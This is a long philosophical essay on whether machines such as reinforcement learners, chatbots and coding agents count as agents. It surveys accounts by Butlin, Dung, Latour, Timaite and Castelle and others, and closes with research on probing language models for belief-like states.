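In supervised learning, the training software gives the machine an example, compares its output with the correct one, and adjusts the machine to reduce the difference. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories this way. If it mistook a panda for a dog, the software supplied the right label, and the mistake did not affect which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the right answer. A system called DQN learned to play Atari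 video games from the image on the screen and the score. Each move affected what appeared on the screen next, and a move that earned no points might be the only way to reach a place where the system could earn many.

Both systems pass a test devised by the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a thing acts when it has learned to respond to what its inner states indicate. A bird learning to eat red pellets, for example, learns to peck when it is in a certain visual state because that state indicates a red pellet. Similarly, AlexNet learns to answer "panda" when a certain pattern of activity occurs inside it because that pattern indicates a picture of a panda. Yet AlexNet isn't pursuing anything. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, which is the value an output has because of what it makes possible later.

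DQN is sensitive to instrumental value because it uses a method called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move it adjusts that estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the learner has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a learner opens a door, which earns no reward, and finds food that it already values at 10. If γ is 0.9 and the learner has so far valued opening the door at 0, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Its estimate for opening the door goes up, so it becomes more likely to open the door because of the food behind it.

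Some simple programs pass Butlin's test and some impressive ones fail. The classic chess program fails because its programmers supplied its planning method and it learned nothing. AlphaZero, which Chai and Railton describe as learning chess by playing against itself, would pass. The bacterium seems to fail because its way of swimming evolved rather than being learned, though Butlin leaves living things for later work. A language model trained only to predict text also fails, however well it writes, because its predictions in training never affected what it had to predict next.

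The model in the failing-test agent has also had reinforcement learning on whole attempts at tasks, in which each output affected what came next. It doesn't matter to Butlin that the network has since stopped learning, because its outputs still come from the right kind of history. But perhaps only some of them do. The agent may rerun the test after each edit because doing so led to success in training, while it may word its plans as it does only because human programmers write that way. Butlin holds that a system becomes an agent gradually, as the right kind of learning comes to explain more of what it does. So some of the failing-test agent's outputs could be actions even if others are not.

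This emphasis on history excludes some systems that behave like agents. Suppose engineers record DQN's moves and use supervised learning to train another network to copy them. The copy may play just as well, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its own training took no account of the consequences of its moves. He also accepts that if a perfect replica of an adult human formed by chance in a swamp, it wouldn't be an agent at first. That is hard to believe, because if the replica saw an alligator and ran, most of us would say that it was running away.

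Butlin looks to history because neither DQN nor AlexNet does much reasoning before it responds, so he doesn't think that what happens in the moment can distinguish them. That is a fair point about those two systems, but other machines work out the consequences of their options before they choose, and we can examine that reasoning.

### A planner and a creature of habit

Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that a learner that uses a model of its environment to search ahead can act for reasons, in a reasonable sense of the phrase. A simple example shows what such a model adds. Two systems have explored a maze many times, and the maze has food worth 10 on the left and food worth 6 on the right.

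One system stores only a value for each turn, 10 for left and 6 for right. The other, a planner, has a model of which food each turn leads to and a separate record of what each food is worth. It uses both to choose a turn and, like the first system, goes left.

Experimenters now make the food on the left worthless and tell both systems without letting them taste it. The planner changes one record from 10 to 0, calculates that turning left will bring 0 and turning right 6, and goes right. The system with stored values still goes left. It has no record of the food to update, and its value for turning left changes only when it turns left and gets a result. If it moves each value halfway towards the latest result, one visit to the worthless food lowers the value of turning left from 10 to 5, and it goes right on its next visit.

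Dung (2025) notes in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that psychologists use tests like this to find out whether an animal is acting from habit or to achieve an outcome. People do both. A woman whose office moved yesterday may drive to the old building this morning out of habit, even though she knows it is empty.

The planner goes right because right leads to the better food. Given the planner's goal, this fact counts in favour of going right, and the planner's representation of the fact helps produce the choice. Butlin therefore thinks such a system acts for a reason. He still counts the system with stored values as a minimal agent, since it too learned from the consequences of its turns.

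But we couldn't always identify a planner from its behaviour alone. Suppose a warning light had sometimes come on during training when the food on the left was bad. The system with stored values could learn separate values for turning left with the light on and with it off. It would then go right as soon as the light came on, without considering any outcome. A good test therefore needs new information that the system hasn't already learned to respond to, which is hard to find for a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. If the programmer told the failing-test agent that the shop was about to delete the second table, the agent might well stop editing that table, but this alone wouldn't show whether it had worked out that the edit was now pointless or had followed a familiar pattern.

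The maze example also leaves out where the values 10 and 6 came from and whether the planner could question if the food was worth having. Dung thinks that calculating outcomes isn't enough for acting for reasons. When you reach for a cup, your brain may calculate where various movements would take your hand, but you can't reflect on those calculations, and they aren't your reasons for reaching. Reasons have to belong to the system as a whole. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine flexibly with one another and with different goals, and if it can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, none of which the planner in the maze does.

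He leaves open whether a system could own its reasons in some simpler way. There is a good case that it could. When a cat finds the front door shut and goes round to the back, the shut door seems to be its reason for doing so, even if the cat never reflects on that reason.

### Agency in five dimensions

Dung doesn't think any single test captures everything we want from the idea of agency. He instead describes each system by its scores on five dimensions, which together make up its agency profile.

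Goal-directedness is the most basic dimension. A system has a minimal degree of it if Dennett's intentional stance helps us predict or understand what it does. It has a high degree if it chooses by comparing the value of outcomes, as the planner in the maze does. A system is minimally autonomous if it can start acting unprompted, and more autonomous if it also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in. Direct impact, which Dung calls efficacy, depends on how much the system can change the world without a person carrying out or supervising the change. Long-term planning begins with Butlin's learned sensitivity to instrumental value and increases with how far ahead the system can plan. The remaining dimension is acting for reasons, which Dung calls intentionality.

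He doesn't compare our four examples himself, but his definitions give them roughly these profiles:

| Dimension | Bacterium | Chess program | Failing-test agent | Human programmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | High, since it compares the outcomes of its moves | At least minimal, and high if it compares outcomes | High |
| Autonomy | Starts by itself but learns very little | Very low, since it waits for a person and follows built-in rules | Mixed, since it waits for an instruction but relies on learning | High |
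| Direct impact | Acts directly on its tiny surroundings | Low, since it changes only a virtual board | Moderate, since it changes working software but a person can stop it | High |
| Long-term planning | None | None, since it didn't learn to plan | Some, within a single job | Can plan years ahead |
| Acting for reasons | None | None | Disputed | Yes |

The failing-test agent can plan, which the bacterium can't do, but unlike the bacterium it waits for someone's instruction. The table shows both differences, whereas a single scale would hide them by simply placing the agent somewhere between the bacterium and the programmer.

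The chess program's score for planning looks wrong, though. The program may look many moves ahead in positions that nobody has ever seen, yet it gets no credit because Dung, following Butlin, counts only learned planning. Dung wants planning to involve some flexibility, but if learning is what matters, it would be clearer to give learning its own row.

Direct impact is also an odd measure of agency. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, have diminished agency because they can do so little without help. But a woman who dictates a memoir with her eyes is acting as fully as one who types it, even if she can do less overall. This dimension therefore seems to measure how much power an agent has more than whether something is an agent.

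### Humans and machines compared

Chai and Railton treat learning and planning separately in their comparison of human and AI agency (updated July 2026), which lists seven capacities. An agent can represent its surroundings and options, have goals, estimate the value of each option, choose on that basis, plan and monitor itself, learn when things don't turn out as expected, and do all of this more or less without outside control.

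A motion-sensitive light switch has barely any of these capacities. A sponge larva has only a precursor to a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds somewhere on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room also has these capacities to a modest degree. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents, provided we remember how limited they are.

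The failing-test agent does much better on this list, not least because it changed its plan when its first edit didn't work. Chai and Railton regard this kind of learning by doing as central to agency, because an action is also an experiment that can show the agent to be wrong about the world. They add that software agents, such as those that write code, are among the most commercially mature, while robots lag behind. They consider keeping a kitchen stocked harder than replying to prompts, since a robot would have to notice what the household eats, move things around in the fridge without knocking them over, and find the dates on the packets.

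People also have consciousness and emotions, but Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have conscious experiences. They say that chatbots lack a unified self and only simulate traits such as supportiveness. Evolution favoured sociable instincts in humans, whereas AI systems learn from human writing without inheriting these instincts.

Not all of these differences affect whether machines act. A machine without sociable instincts may be dangerous, but a ruthless loner acts as much as anyone else. Better robots would narrow the gap in physical skill. The lack of a unified self is more serious, because it makes it harder to say whose goals and expectations the list describes.

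### Is it an agent?

Dung thinks his profile of agency can also answer whether something is an agent at all. A system without even minimal goal-directedness isn't an agent, because the other four dimensions presuppose some goal. One system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. On this account, all four of our examples are agents, and the human programmer has more agency than the failing-test agent. Neither the failing-test agent nor the bacterium has more agency than the other.

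But the yes-or-no part of this answer comes entirely from Dennett's low threshold, which many critics reject. Barandiaran and colleagues, for instance, would deny that a goal is the system's own just because it helps us predict what the system does. Filling in the other rows of the table won't change their minds. Dung also assumes that artificial agents are conceptually possible, since an account that ruled them out couldn't describe how machines differ in agency. That assumption is reasonable for comparing machines, but it gives no reason to abandon the view that machines can't be agents.

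Van Lier wants to keep a narrower yes-or-no notion, on which an agent is something that things can be "up to". She applies it to self-driving laboratories, in which AI software designs experiments and a robot carries them out. Such a laboratory does work that only researchers used to do, but it often forms its hypotheses by a method that people fixed in advance. Van Lier doesn't decide whether it is autonomous or just highly automated. She thinks the question is still useful because it forces us to say what we mean by autonomy. She also suggests that a machine might be autonomous up to a point, so even her narrower notion may have degrees.

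*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) seeks a sharper distinction, arguing that all agents share one essential property, the ability to model the outcomes of different possible actions. The planner in the maze has this ability, but the system with stored values doesn't, so only the planner would be an agent. The classic chess program also seems to qualify, although it fails Butlin's test.

Finding an essential property of agency would settle a lot, but it isn't clear that one ability could explain the rest of agency the way water's composition, H2O, explains why it boils, freezes and dissolves salt as it does. A cat looks ahead, learns, wants things and moves about unprompted, so we rarely have to ask which of these makes it an agent. Machines can have some of these features without the others. The chess program looks ahead without learning, and the failing-test agent plans but waits for an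 instruction. This makes it less likely that the word "agent" refers to a single hidden property.

For many purposes, then, we lose little by replacing the question of whether a machine is an agent with a profile of its features. A programmer deciding whether to let an agent edit files without permission needs to know what it can change and how far ahead it can plan. Dung suggests that these features, together with autonomy, affect how likely a machine is to gain power against people's wishes, and that its ability to reflect on its interests might affect whether those interests matter morally. Just knowing that a machine is an agent wouldn't help much with either question. Timaite and Castelle (2025) would reject even the profile, since they argue in *Agents Without Agency* that agency emerges from social interactions and isn't a measurable property of an individual.

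But a profile describes a system, so it can't establish whether a particular event was an action. The human programmer has the highest profile in the table, yet if she sneezes and her hand hits the delete key, she hasn't acted. Davidson's climber had every capacity on Dung's list and on Chai and Railton's when his grip loosened. However detailed the failing-test agent's profile is, we can't use it to determine whether correcting the second table was an action, because that depends on what produced the edit.

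## Agency as dependent on context and changing over time

A surgeon who makes a hundred decisions a day at work may get to make very few as a patient in another hospital. Her actions on Friday may also make sense only in light of what she did on Monday and what she hopes for next year. Some philosophers and sociologists conclude that agency varies with the setting and takes shape over time, rather than being a fixed trait like height. If they are right, machines might have some agency without having anything like a complete human mind.

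Some people who say that agency depends on context mean that a machine has agency of its own, but more in some settings than in others. Others mean that agency exists only in how machines and people interact, not inside either of them. People can be wrong about a machine's agency if the machine has it on its own, but it is hard to see how they could be wrong if treating the machine as an agent is what makes it one.

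### A car in Lisbon

Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, argue against threshold accounts, on which anything that fails to meet certain fixed conditions is not an agent. Himma's requirement of consciousness is one example. They object that philosophers usually base such conditions on healthy adults. A young child who grabs another child's toy does so on purpose, even if he can't understand the consequences, and even adults may not always meet the conditions. They also think that thresholds hinder ethics, because someone who has decided that no machine acts has little reason to look closely at what a particular machine did.

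Symons and Abumusab's main example is a Tesla that crashes while on autopilot. To decide how much blame the driver and the company each deserve, we need to know which decisions the software made, which the driver made, and what the software can handle. It works well on a motorway, where there is little to keep track of, but less well in a busy city centre. It may have no social agency at all. When an ambulance has to get down a narrow street in Lisbon, pedestrians might expect a car to drive partly onto the pavement to make room, but in San Francisco this might alarm them. Local drivers know what people expect. When Symons and Abumusab were writing, the autopilot didn't seem able to adapt to such differences.

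Symons and Abumusab make a related point about anti-lock brakes. When sensors detect that a wheel is about to lock, a control unit rapidly releases and reapplies the pressure on that wheel so that the driver can still steer. This happens too fast for her to notice. They say that the brakes extend or supplement her agency, and that she can't be morally responsible for decisions the control unit makes in fractions of a second.

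We have to separate what the software did from what the driver did, but we can do that without deciding whether the software acted. A crash investigator can establish that the software steered left two seconds before the driver touched the wheel, and she can compare this with what the company told its customers. She would investigate faulty brakes the same way. Few people would say the brakes had acted, since they are hardly more complicated than a thermostat.

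The car example also confuses agency with skill. If a surgeon with no flying experience has to land a plane, she will do it badly, but pressing the wrong button is as much an action as making a perfect incision. Similarly, driving worse in Lisbon doesn't show that the car has less agency there.

Symons and Abumusab could reply that the surgeon is at least trying to land the plane. If nothing in the car's software registers that the ambulance needs to get past, the car isn't even trying to let it through. So a machine's agency may really vary with the setting, because there are some things it can try to do and others it can't. The failing-test agent might be able to try to find the cause of an error in the shop's code, but it can't try to spare the feelings of the colleague who wrote the faulty table if nothing in the agent registers that she has feelings. Asking what the agent can try to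 do in a particular setting is better than asking whether it has agency in general. Dung's dimensions also allow for degrees, but they describe a system as a whole, and a system may be able to try much more in one setting than in another. This approach still leaves open whether the agent ever tries to do anything, because software can do something well without trying to do it.

### Chatbots in company

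Symons and Abumusab's boldest claim is that chatbots are already social agents. They mean that chatbots respond to social norms and, without anyone directing each step, intervene in ways that change how people treat one another. One of their examples is CarynAI, a "virtual girlfriend" that the Snapchat influencer Caryn Marjorie trained on recordings of herself. She charged a dollar a minute and had about 1,000 customers by May 2023. Another is an assistant from Google that could attend a meeting in a user's place. If everybody sent an assistant, meetings in their current form would disappear. Products like these could change dating or office life even if every customer was satisfied.

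Symons and Abumusab argue that chatbots meet a minimal standard of agency. They apply to conversation the conditions for agency that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009. In their view, a chatbot is an individual because a conversation needs distinguishable parties, and it is a source of activity because its internal constraints shape what it says. Chatbots also follow norms, such as the 23 rules that DeepMind built into its chatbot Sparrow.

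The last step doesn't work, because the 2009 conditions require an agent's own organisation to generate its norms, and DeepMind supplied Sparrow's. Barandiaran himself denies that language models qualify. The step about individuality is also doubtful. Symons and Abumusab rightly say it begs the question to deny that people really converse with chatbots on the grounds that only an agent can converse. But it equally begs the question to infer that there must be an agent because we call the exchange a conversation. Mallory, for example, would say the exchange is make-believe.

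Strasser (2024) proposes a middle position that treats exchanges with language models as "quasi-social". These exchanges draw on people's social skills in a way that isn't entirely fictional or pointless, so they are more than tool use but not fully social. This fits CarynAI's customers quite well. It also explains how a chatbot could disrupt dating or meetings whether or not it acts.

Although Symons and Abumusab are generous in attributing agency to chatbots, they insist that whether something is an agent can't depend on how people perceive it. They point out that companies build chatbots that call themselves "I" and mention pasts they never had, which encourages customers to see them as people. If perception were enough, a company could turn its chatbot into an agent just by making it seem more like a person.

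### Habit, imagination and judgement

In *What Is Agency?*, Emirbayer and Mische (1998) pay more attention to time. They complain that their fellow sociologists tend to notice only one part of agency. Some focus on routine, others on the pursuit of goals and others on deliberation. Emirbayer and Mische think that all three are present in everything people do, like the notes of a chord, although one may be louder than the others.

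Through habit, people use what they learned in the past to act in the present. A nurse who has taken blood thousands of times does it without much thought, but she still has to recognise which of her routines suits each patient. Emirbayer and Mische count habit as part of agency because selecting and applying a routine takes some attention and effort. They cite Aristotle, who distinguished settled habits from mechanical behaviour because habits also reflect a person's desires and decisions.

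People use imagination to picture various futures for themselves, and they rearrange what they have learned in light of their hopes and fears. The nurse may picture herself as a midwife and start to see her present job as preparation. People use judgement in the present to choose among possible courses of action as circumstances change, for instance when a patient turns pale at the sight of the needle. The choice can be moral as well as practical, since the nurse may have to decide whether it is right to go on.

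The failing-test agent shows something like habit when it starts by running the test and reading the error message, as programmers usually do. It also selects among the responses it learned in training. When the test failed a second time, it looked for another place where the code stored month lengths instead of adding the same leap-year check again. Its routines differ from the nurse's in where they come from and how they change. The nurse formed her routine by taking blood, and each patient can alter it a little. The agent's routines come mostly from people's writing and from earlier training. Repairing the shop's code doesn't change the network, and at most the agent will save a note for next time.

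The agent's plan resembles imagination because it describes a state that doesn't exist yet, in which the code handles leap years and the test passes. The agent's later edits fit that description. But Emirbayer and Mische tie imagination to hopes, fears and desires, and nothing in the episode suggests that the agent fears a failing test. The plan also describes no future beyond the job, while the human programmer can imagine the shop without next-day delivery or her own life without the shop.

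The agent's response to the second failure is the closest match. Emirbayer and Mische draw on the American philosopher George Herbert Mead's idea that a new event makes people revise their view of the past as well as their plans. The agent likewise treated its first edit as half of the solution, rather than all of it, when it revised its plan. The episode shows no sign of moral judgement, however, such as asking whether the shop should promise next-day delivery at all. Mead and other pragmatists also thought that people's aims change along with their methods, whereas the agent's aim stayed the same. These differences are weak evidence against the agent, because a human programmer fixing the same bug would probably also have kept the same aim and given no thought to morality.

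The agent has a rough counterpart to each of the three, and the match is best for judgement, at least of the practical kind. This is enough to answer the claim that a machine can only repeat its past. But Emirbayer and Mische wouldn't conclude that the agent has agency. They call their view relational because people always act towards other people and things, but they say agency has to originate in the self, not in a person's surroundings. They understand the self as a kind of internal conversation. They admit that firms and states don't fit easily into their theory unless we give them the same standing as human selves, and an AI agent would raise the same difficulty. It produces text addressed only to itself, such as its plan, but whether this amounts to a self in conversation is as disputed as whether the plan is really a plan.

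Describing agency as dynamic therefore doesn't automatically make machines agents. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also call agency dynamic and relational, but they deny that current AI systems have even its basic form. They say that these systems work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives and don't adapt to new situations. This is too sweeping, since the failing-test agent did adapt when its first repair didn't work. Their additional point that people chose the objective is better supported.

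### Whatever makes a difference

The French sociologist Bruno Latour and his followers made agency even less dependent on the mind. As Timaite and Castelle explain, Latour complained that if only people with intentions can act, we can't see how a hammer, a basket, a door closer or a cat could act. He proposed that an actor is anything that makes a difference.

This understandably appeals to sociologists. Suppose an office puts up a notice asking people to close the door, and nobody does. The manager then fits a door closer, and the door stays shut. An explanation of why the office is warmer this winter would miss the most important part if it covered only people's intentions and left out the door closer.

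By this standard the failing-test agent is an actor. So is the failing test, since without it there would have been no repair, and so are the second table of month lengths and the error message. Latour's definition therefore gives us no way to decide whether the agent fixed the bug in a sense that the error message didn't. Van Lier's complaint about a notion of agency that covers earthquakes applies even more strongly here, because Latour doesn't require an actor to adapt.

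Latour's followers could say that they never meant to answer that question. They want to find out what makes a difference in a particular case without assuming that only people can. That is a sensible way to do research, but "actor" then means anything worth including in the explanation. Calling the door closer an actor in this sense does not show that it does things in the sense in which the manager does.

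In *The Mangle of Practice* (1995), Andrew Pickering, who studies the history and sociology of science, describes laboratory work as a "dance of agency" in which human and material agency take turns. Physicists build a detector and then stand back to see what it does. If it doesn't do what they wanted, they change the detector, their plans or both, and stand back again.

Within a programming job, the AI agent has the physicists' part in this dance. It makes an edit, waits while the test runs, meets resistance and changes its plan. In relation to the programmer, who types an instruction, waits while the agent works and then reads the result, the agent seems to have the detector's part. Pickering doesn't treat the two parts as the same, since he grants that people act with intentions and goals, while machines and the rest of the material world don't. So if the agent can fill the human part,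 we have reason to ask whether it does so by having intentions. We can't answer that from the dance, because we can describe the sequence of steps without saying what produces them.

### Agency as something others grant

Timaite and Castelle criticize Latour for leaving out power and accountability, and philosophers for assuming that agency belongs to an individual. They apply the second criticism even to Symons and Abumusab, who allow for many kinds and degrees of agency but still treat it as something a chatbot has. Timaite and Castelle see agency as something people attribute to one another and sometimes to things, so they think we should study when people do this and what follows from it.

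The view that agency depends on context draws partly on anthropology. In some languages, including Samoan, speakers can mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". Anthropologists can use these markers to learn whom speakers regard as responsible for an event. Responsibility is easier to hide in English, where a company can announce that "mistakes were made" without saying who made them.

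Timaite and Castelle take their definition of agency from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide it into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame one's behaviour and ask for reasons, and that one has rights and duties to do certain things. Timaite and Castelle compared six influential definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research. All six included control and design, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's also included anticipation and any part of accountability.

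They suggest three tests for today's AI agents: whether you would praise or blame the agent, whether it can answer for what it did rather than only produce an explanation afterwards, and whether you would give it a present and expect one in return. Exchanging gifts is one of the oldest ways for people to put one another under an obligation, and few people would give an AI agent a present. They think these ideas still sound absurd when applied to AI agents, so they predicted that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent". That looks doubtful as a forecast about sales.

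Timaite and Castelle also worry about who benefits when we call a program "agentic". If an AI agent deletes a customer's records, the company that made it would often prefer people to say that the agent did it. Timaite and Castelle call this way of avoiding liability "agency washing", and it could become easier if the law ever recognised AI agents as persons. They favour treating agency as something like a licence. Regulators could decide what an AI agent may do and who must answer for it, much as California has granted and withdrawn permission for self-driving cars to operate.

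The danger is real, but blame can also shift the other way. A company that insists its car is only a tool can say the driver was in control all along, as Tesla did after the fatal crash in 2016. Symons and Abumusab want to identify the car's own decisions partly so that we don't blame drivers for what only the software could have controlled. A company's motive for calling its product an agent, or a tool, gives us reason to check the claim but doesn't make it false. As with responsibility gaps, we can hold the makers responsible whichever word is correct.

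### What people say and what they do

Timaite and Castelle cite an experiment by Fabian Anicker and Florian Golo Flaßhoff (2024), in which people interacted with ChatGPT and then filled in a questionnaire. The chatbot took on the qualities of an agent for only some of them. If agency depends on attribution, the same software was an agent for some of these people and not for others.

A larger survey suggests that people don't generally attribute much agency to AI. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) builds on research from 2007 in which people judged the minds of 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God. Their answers differed mainly in how far they thought an entity could plan and act, which the researchers called agency, and how far it could sense and feel, which they called experience. In the new study, according to the Sentience Institute, 975 people rated 26 entities. On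 average, they placed the AI systems between inanimate objects and ants for agency. They rated ChatGPT no more capable of feeling pleasure and pain than a rock.

Göldi (2024) observes in *Flexibility in Chatbot Identity Perception* that users think of chatbots as machines but treat them as social actors. Symons and Abumusab mention someone who told a chatbot that they knew it wasn't real, but still thanked it and wanted to send it pictures of a happy family trip to Disneyland.

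This creates a difficulty for the attribution view, because ChatGPT has less agency than an ant if we go by what people say in a survey, but a good deal more if we go by how they behave. Saying that it has agency in one sense but not in another would make the word "attribution" cover two things that can conflict within the same person.

People's sense of their own agency can also differ from what they say about it. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* describes an experiment in which people did a task either alone or alongside a virtual partner called Bobby. With Bobby present, they said they felt less in control and less responsible for the outcome. But they also judged the time between their action and its result to be shorter, which the researchers took as a sign that their unconscious sense of agency had grown stronger. Their answers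 support Timaite and Castelle's worry, since they suggest that merely working next to an artificial agent can make people feel that less is up to them, though the timing result is harder to interpret.

We also have reason to doubt people's impressions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) discusses the idea that humans evolved to detect agents too readily, because when leaves rustle, it is safer to assume a lion than the wind. The paper suggests that this might help explain why chatbots seem so much like people. A post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute adds that for infants who can't yet speak, the ability to communicate is often a better sign of an agent than physical resemblance. For most of human history it was an excellent sign, because only people communicated in language. Familiarity doesn't seem to weaken the impression. The University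 of Waterloo's *AI conscious most people say yes* describes research in which people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to think it conscious. Consciousness isn't agency, and the people readiest to see a mind in ChatGPT may simply have used it more. But if regular use does strengthen the impression, more and more people could come to see chatbots as agents even if the chatbots stay the same.

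### Whether everyone could be wrong

According to the Greek historian Herodotus, when a storm destroyed the bridges that the Persian king Xerxes had built across the Hellespont, Xerxes ordered his men to give the water three hundred lashes and tell it that it had wronged him. He held the strait responsible for the damage. If agency were only a matter of attribution, the Hellespont would have been an agent, at least for Xerxes.

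Timaite and Castelle accept something close to this about language models. They think that when researchers tell a model in an experiment that it wants to achieve some goal and then look for deception, the researchers have already assumed that the model is an accountable agent. They conclude that by their own relational standard, such models are agents, but only for those researchers. They mean this as a criticism, but if attribution is all there is to agency, it is hard to see what the researchers have got wrong. The criticism needs some fact about the model that the researchers could be mistaken about.

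The opposite error is worse. For much of the nineteenth century, English law treated a married woman as unable to make most contracts in her own name. She lacked a legal status that other people could grant or withhold. But she still ran a household, argued, saved and made plans, and this was one of the best arguments for changing the law. If her agency had depended on other people attributing it to her, her critics would have been right that she lacked it, as long as there were enough of them.

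Treating someone as an agent, for example by blaming them or granting them a licence, is also itself an act. If I am an agent only because you treat me as one, and you are an agent only because I treat you as one, it is unclear how either of us first became an agent. Defenders can reply that we learn to act by growing up among people who already treat us as agents, as children learn to speak because adults talk to them before they can answer. This is a plausible account of how people develop the ability to act. But a child who has learned to speak can talk to herself when alone, and a hermit whom everyone believes dead can still chop wood, so people who have the ability can use it when nobody is treating them as agents.

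People create some kinds of agency by agreement. A person can be a company's authorised representative, or a licensed driver, only if others give them that position. Moral and legal accountability may be partly like this too. A regulator might one day give an AI agent the authority to sign contracts for the shop. But the regulator's decision couldn't make it true that the agent was acting, rather than transmitting someone else's action, when it corrected the second table. *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, by Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, studies risks that arise from how people attribute things such as social roles to chatbots. An attribution can be a misattribution only if something besides the attribution makes it right or wrong.

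### Children, sleepwalkers and hostages

The remaining argument is that we can't fairly require machines to have full adult agency, because human agency itself varies so much. Children have less of it than adults, and the same adult may have less when asleep, drunk or under threat.

Sleepwalking is a difficult case for defenders of machine agency because it suggests that a machine could adapt well to its setting from moment to moment and still not act. In 1987 a Canadian, Kenneth Parks, drove about 23 kilometres to the home of his wife's parents, where he killed her mother and badly injured her father. The jury accepted that he had been asleep throughout and acquitted him. If the jury was right, his body steered through traffic and found the house, but he wasn't acting, or at least not voluntarily. That is a much more impressive response to a changing environment than anti-lock brakes can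 manage.

Theories of agency differ on what was missing in Parks's case. Someone who ties agency to consciousness will say that he wasn't awake. Someone who holds the standard theory can say that what he did wasn't properly connected to his beliefs, desires and plans, since he was on good terms with his wife's parents. On the standard theory, the failing-test agent may have a stronger claim to agency than the sleepwalking Parks, because its edits at least fit its stated plan and its task.

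People acting under threat provide stronger support for the claim that machines can have agency. A bank clerk who empties the till at gunpoint is still acting, and acting sensibly, even though the robber gave her the goal and left her no acceptable alternative. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people formed by severe oppression, because training imposes "values" on the systems that they can't critically revise. This may be a good reason to deny that the systems govern themselves. But a man raised never to question his father still acts when he carries out his father's orders. If the comparison is accurate, it suggests that AI systems could act without being autonomous.

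But the clerk and the obedient son have their own desires, which the AI agent may lack, and these explain why they act on imposed goals. The clerk hands over the money because she wants to live, and the son obeys because he wants approval or fears punishment. We call the clerk's freedom or the sleepwalker's control reduced because we know what they can do at other times. Similarly, we say that a man with a broken leg walks badly, but we wouldn't say that of a table, which can't walk at all. The fact that people can partly lose a capacity, or fail to use it, doesn't show that something that never had it must have a small share.

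A toddler's case is different because he has never had an adult's capacities. When he grabs a toy, he acts because he wants it now, and he would be acting just as much if an illness meant that his mind would never develop further. His agency therefore doesn't depend on his growing up, though some people will say it does. So Symons and Abumusab are right that something can act without being much like a healthy adult. But their example supports calling the failing-test agent an agent only if it has something that plays the same role as the toddler's wanting. It doesn't need an adult's powers of reflection, but we won't find what it does need by looking only at its surroundings or at how people treat it.

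## Do machines have states that work as beliefs, goals and intentions?

Researchers can examine a machine more directly than a toddler when they look for something that works like the toddler's wanting. They can read or change any number in a language model's network, wipe the conversation and run the same sentence again. They have used this access, along with ordinary questioning, to look for beliefs, intentions and goals.

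### What such a state would have to do

Suppose the failing-test agent believes that the second table of month lengths is wrong. The same state should help produce its edit, its final report, and its answer if the programmer asks which file she should worry about. The state should stay the same if she rephrases the question, but change in response to evidence, such as a comment in the file explaining that the table is for a calendar without leap years. If engineers altered the state directly, the agent should act as though it no longer held the belief, for instance by leaving the table alone.

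*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes standards close to these tests. A belief-like state should be accurate on matters the model should know about, be coherent, take the same form across different subjects, and affect what the model writes. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. We can test for goals and intentions in much the same way, but a goal should also guide the choice of means, and an intention should normally last until the agent carries it out.

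All of these tests concern what a state does. Even if a machine passed every one, Himma would deny that it had beliefs if it felt nothing. Barandiaran and colleagues would still deny that its goals were its own. The results matter most to people who think that any state that functions as a belief is a belief, and to Semler, who looked for such states in current systems and concluded that the systems had none.

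### Looking for beliefs inside the network

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann argue that accurate beliefs could help a model predict text. Their argument makes it a serious possibility that models have beliefs, but doesn't show that they do. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that accurate beliefs don't help in every situation, and that a system can sometimes do well without any. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a rival explanation, that models rely on memorised text and shallow shortcuts. They reject it as a general account, but early attempts to find beliefs inside networks showed how easily a shortcut can be mistaken for a belief.

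The usual tool for finding beliefs is a probe, a small separate program that receives some of a network's internal numbers while the network processes a sentence. The probe learns to sort true sentences from false ones using only these numbers, so if it succeeds, they must carry some information that correlates with truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann retested a kind of probe that had seemed to work. The probes were accurate 81 to 83 per cent of the time on simple scientific facts. But when the sentences contained a negation, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than guessing. Training on other negated sentences raised it only to between 53 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that accompanies truth in simple sentences, rather than truth itself. Another kind of probe, designed to find states that flip when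 a sentence is negated, mostly learned to detect the negation.

Even a probe that handles negation may be detecting something other than truth, since most true sentences in such tests are also widely believed and easy to check online. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) identifies several flawed assumptions in existing probes and introduces a probe that can also classify a statement as neither true nor false. This is an improvement because anyone with beliefs also has no opinion about many things.

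Beliefs can be false, so a probe for beliefs should sometimes disagree with the facts. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that probes applied to models' own answers may detect what a model takes to be true, even when it is wrong. The probes' readings helped predict whether a model would retract a wrong answer. This is better evidence of belief than a high quiz score because it connects the state to something else the model does.

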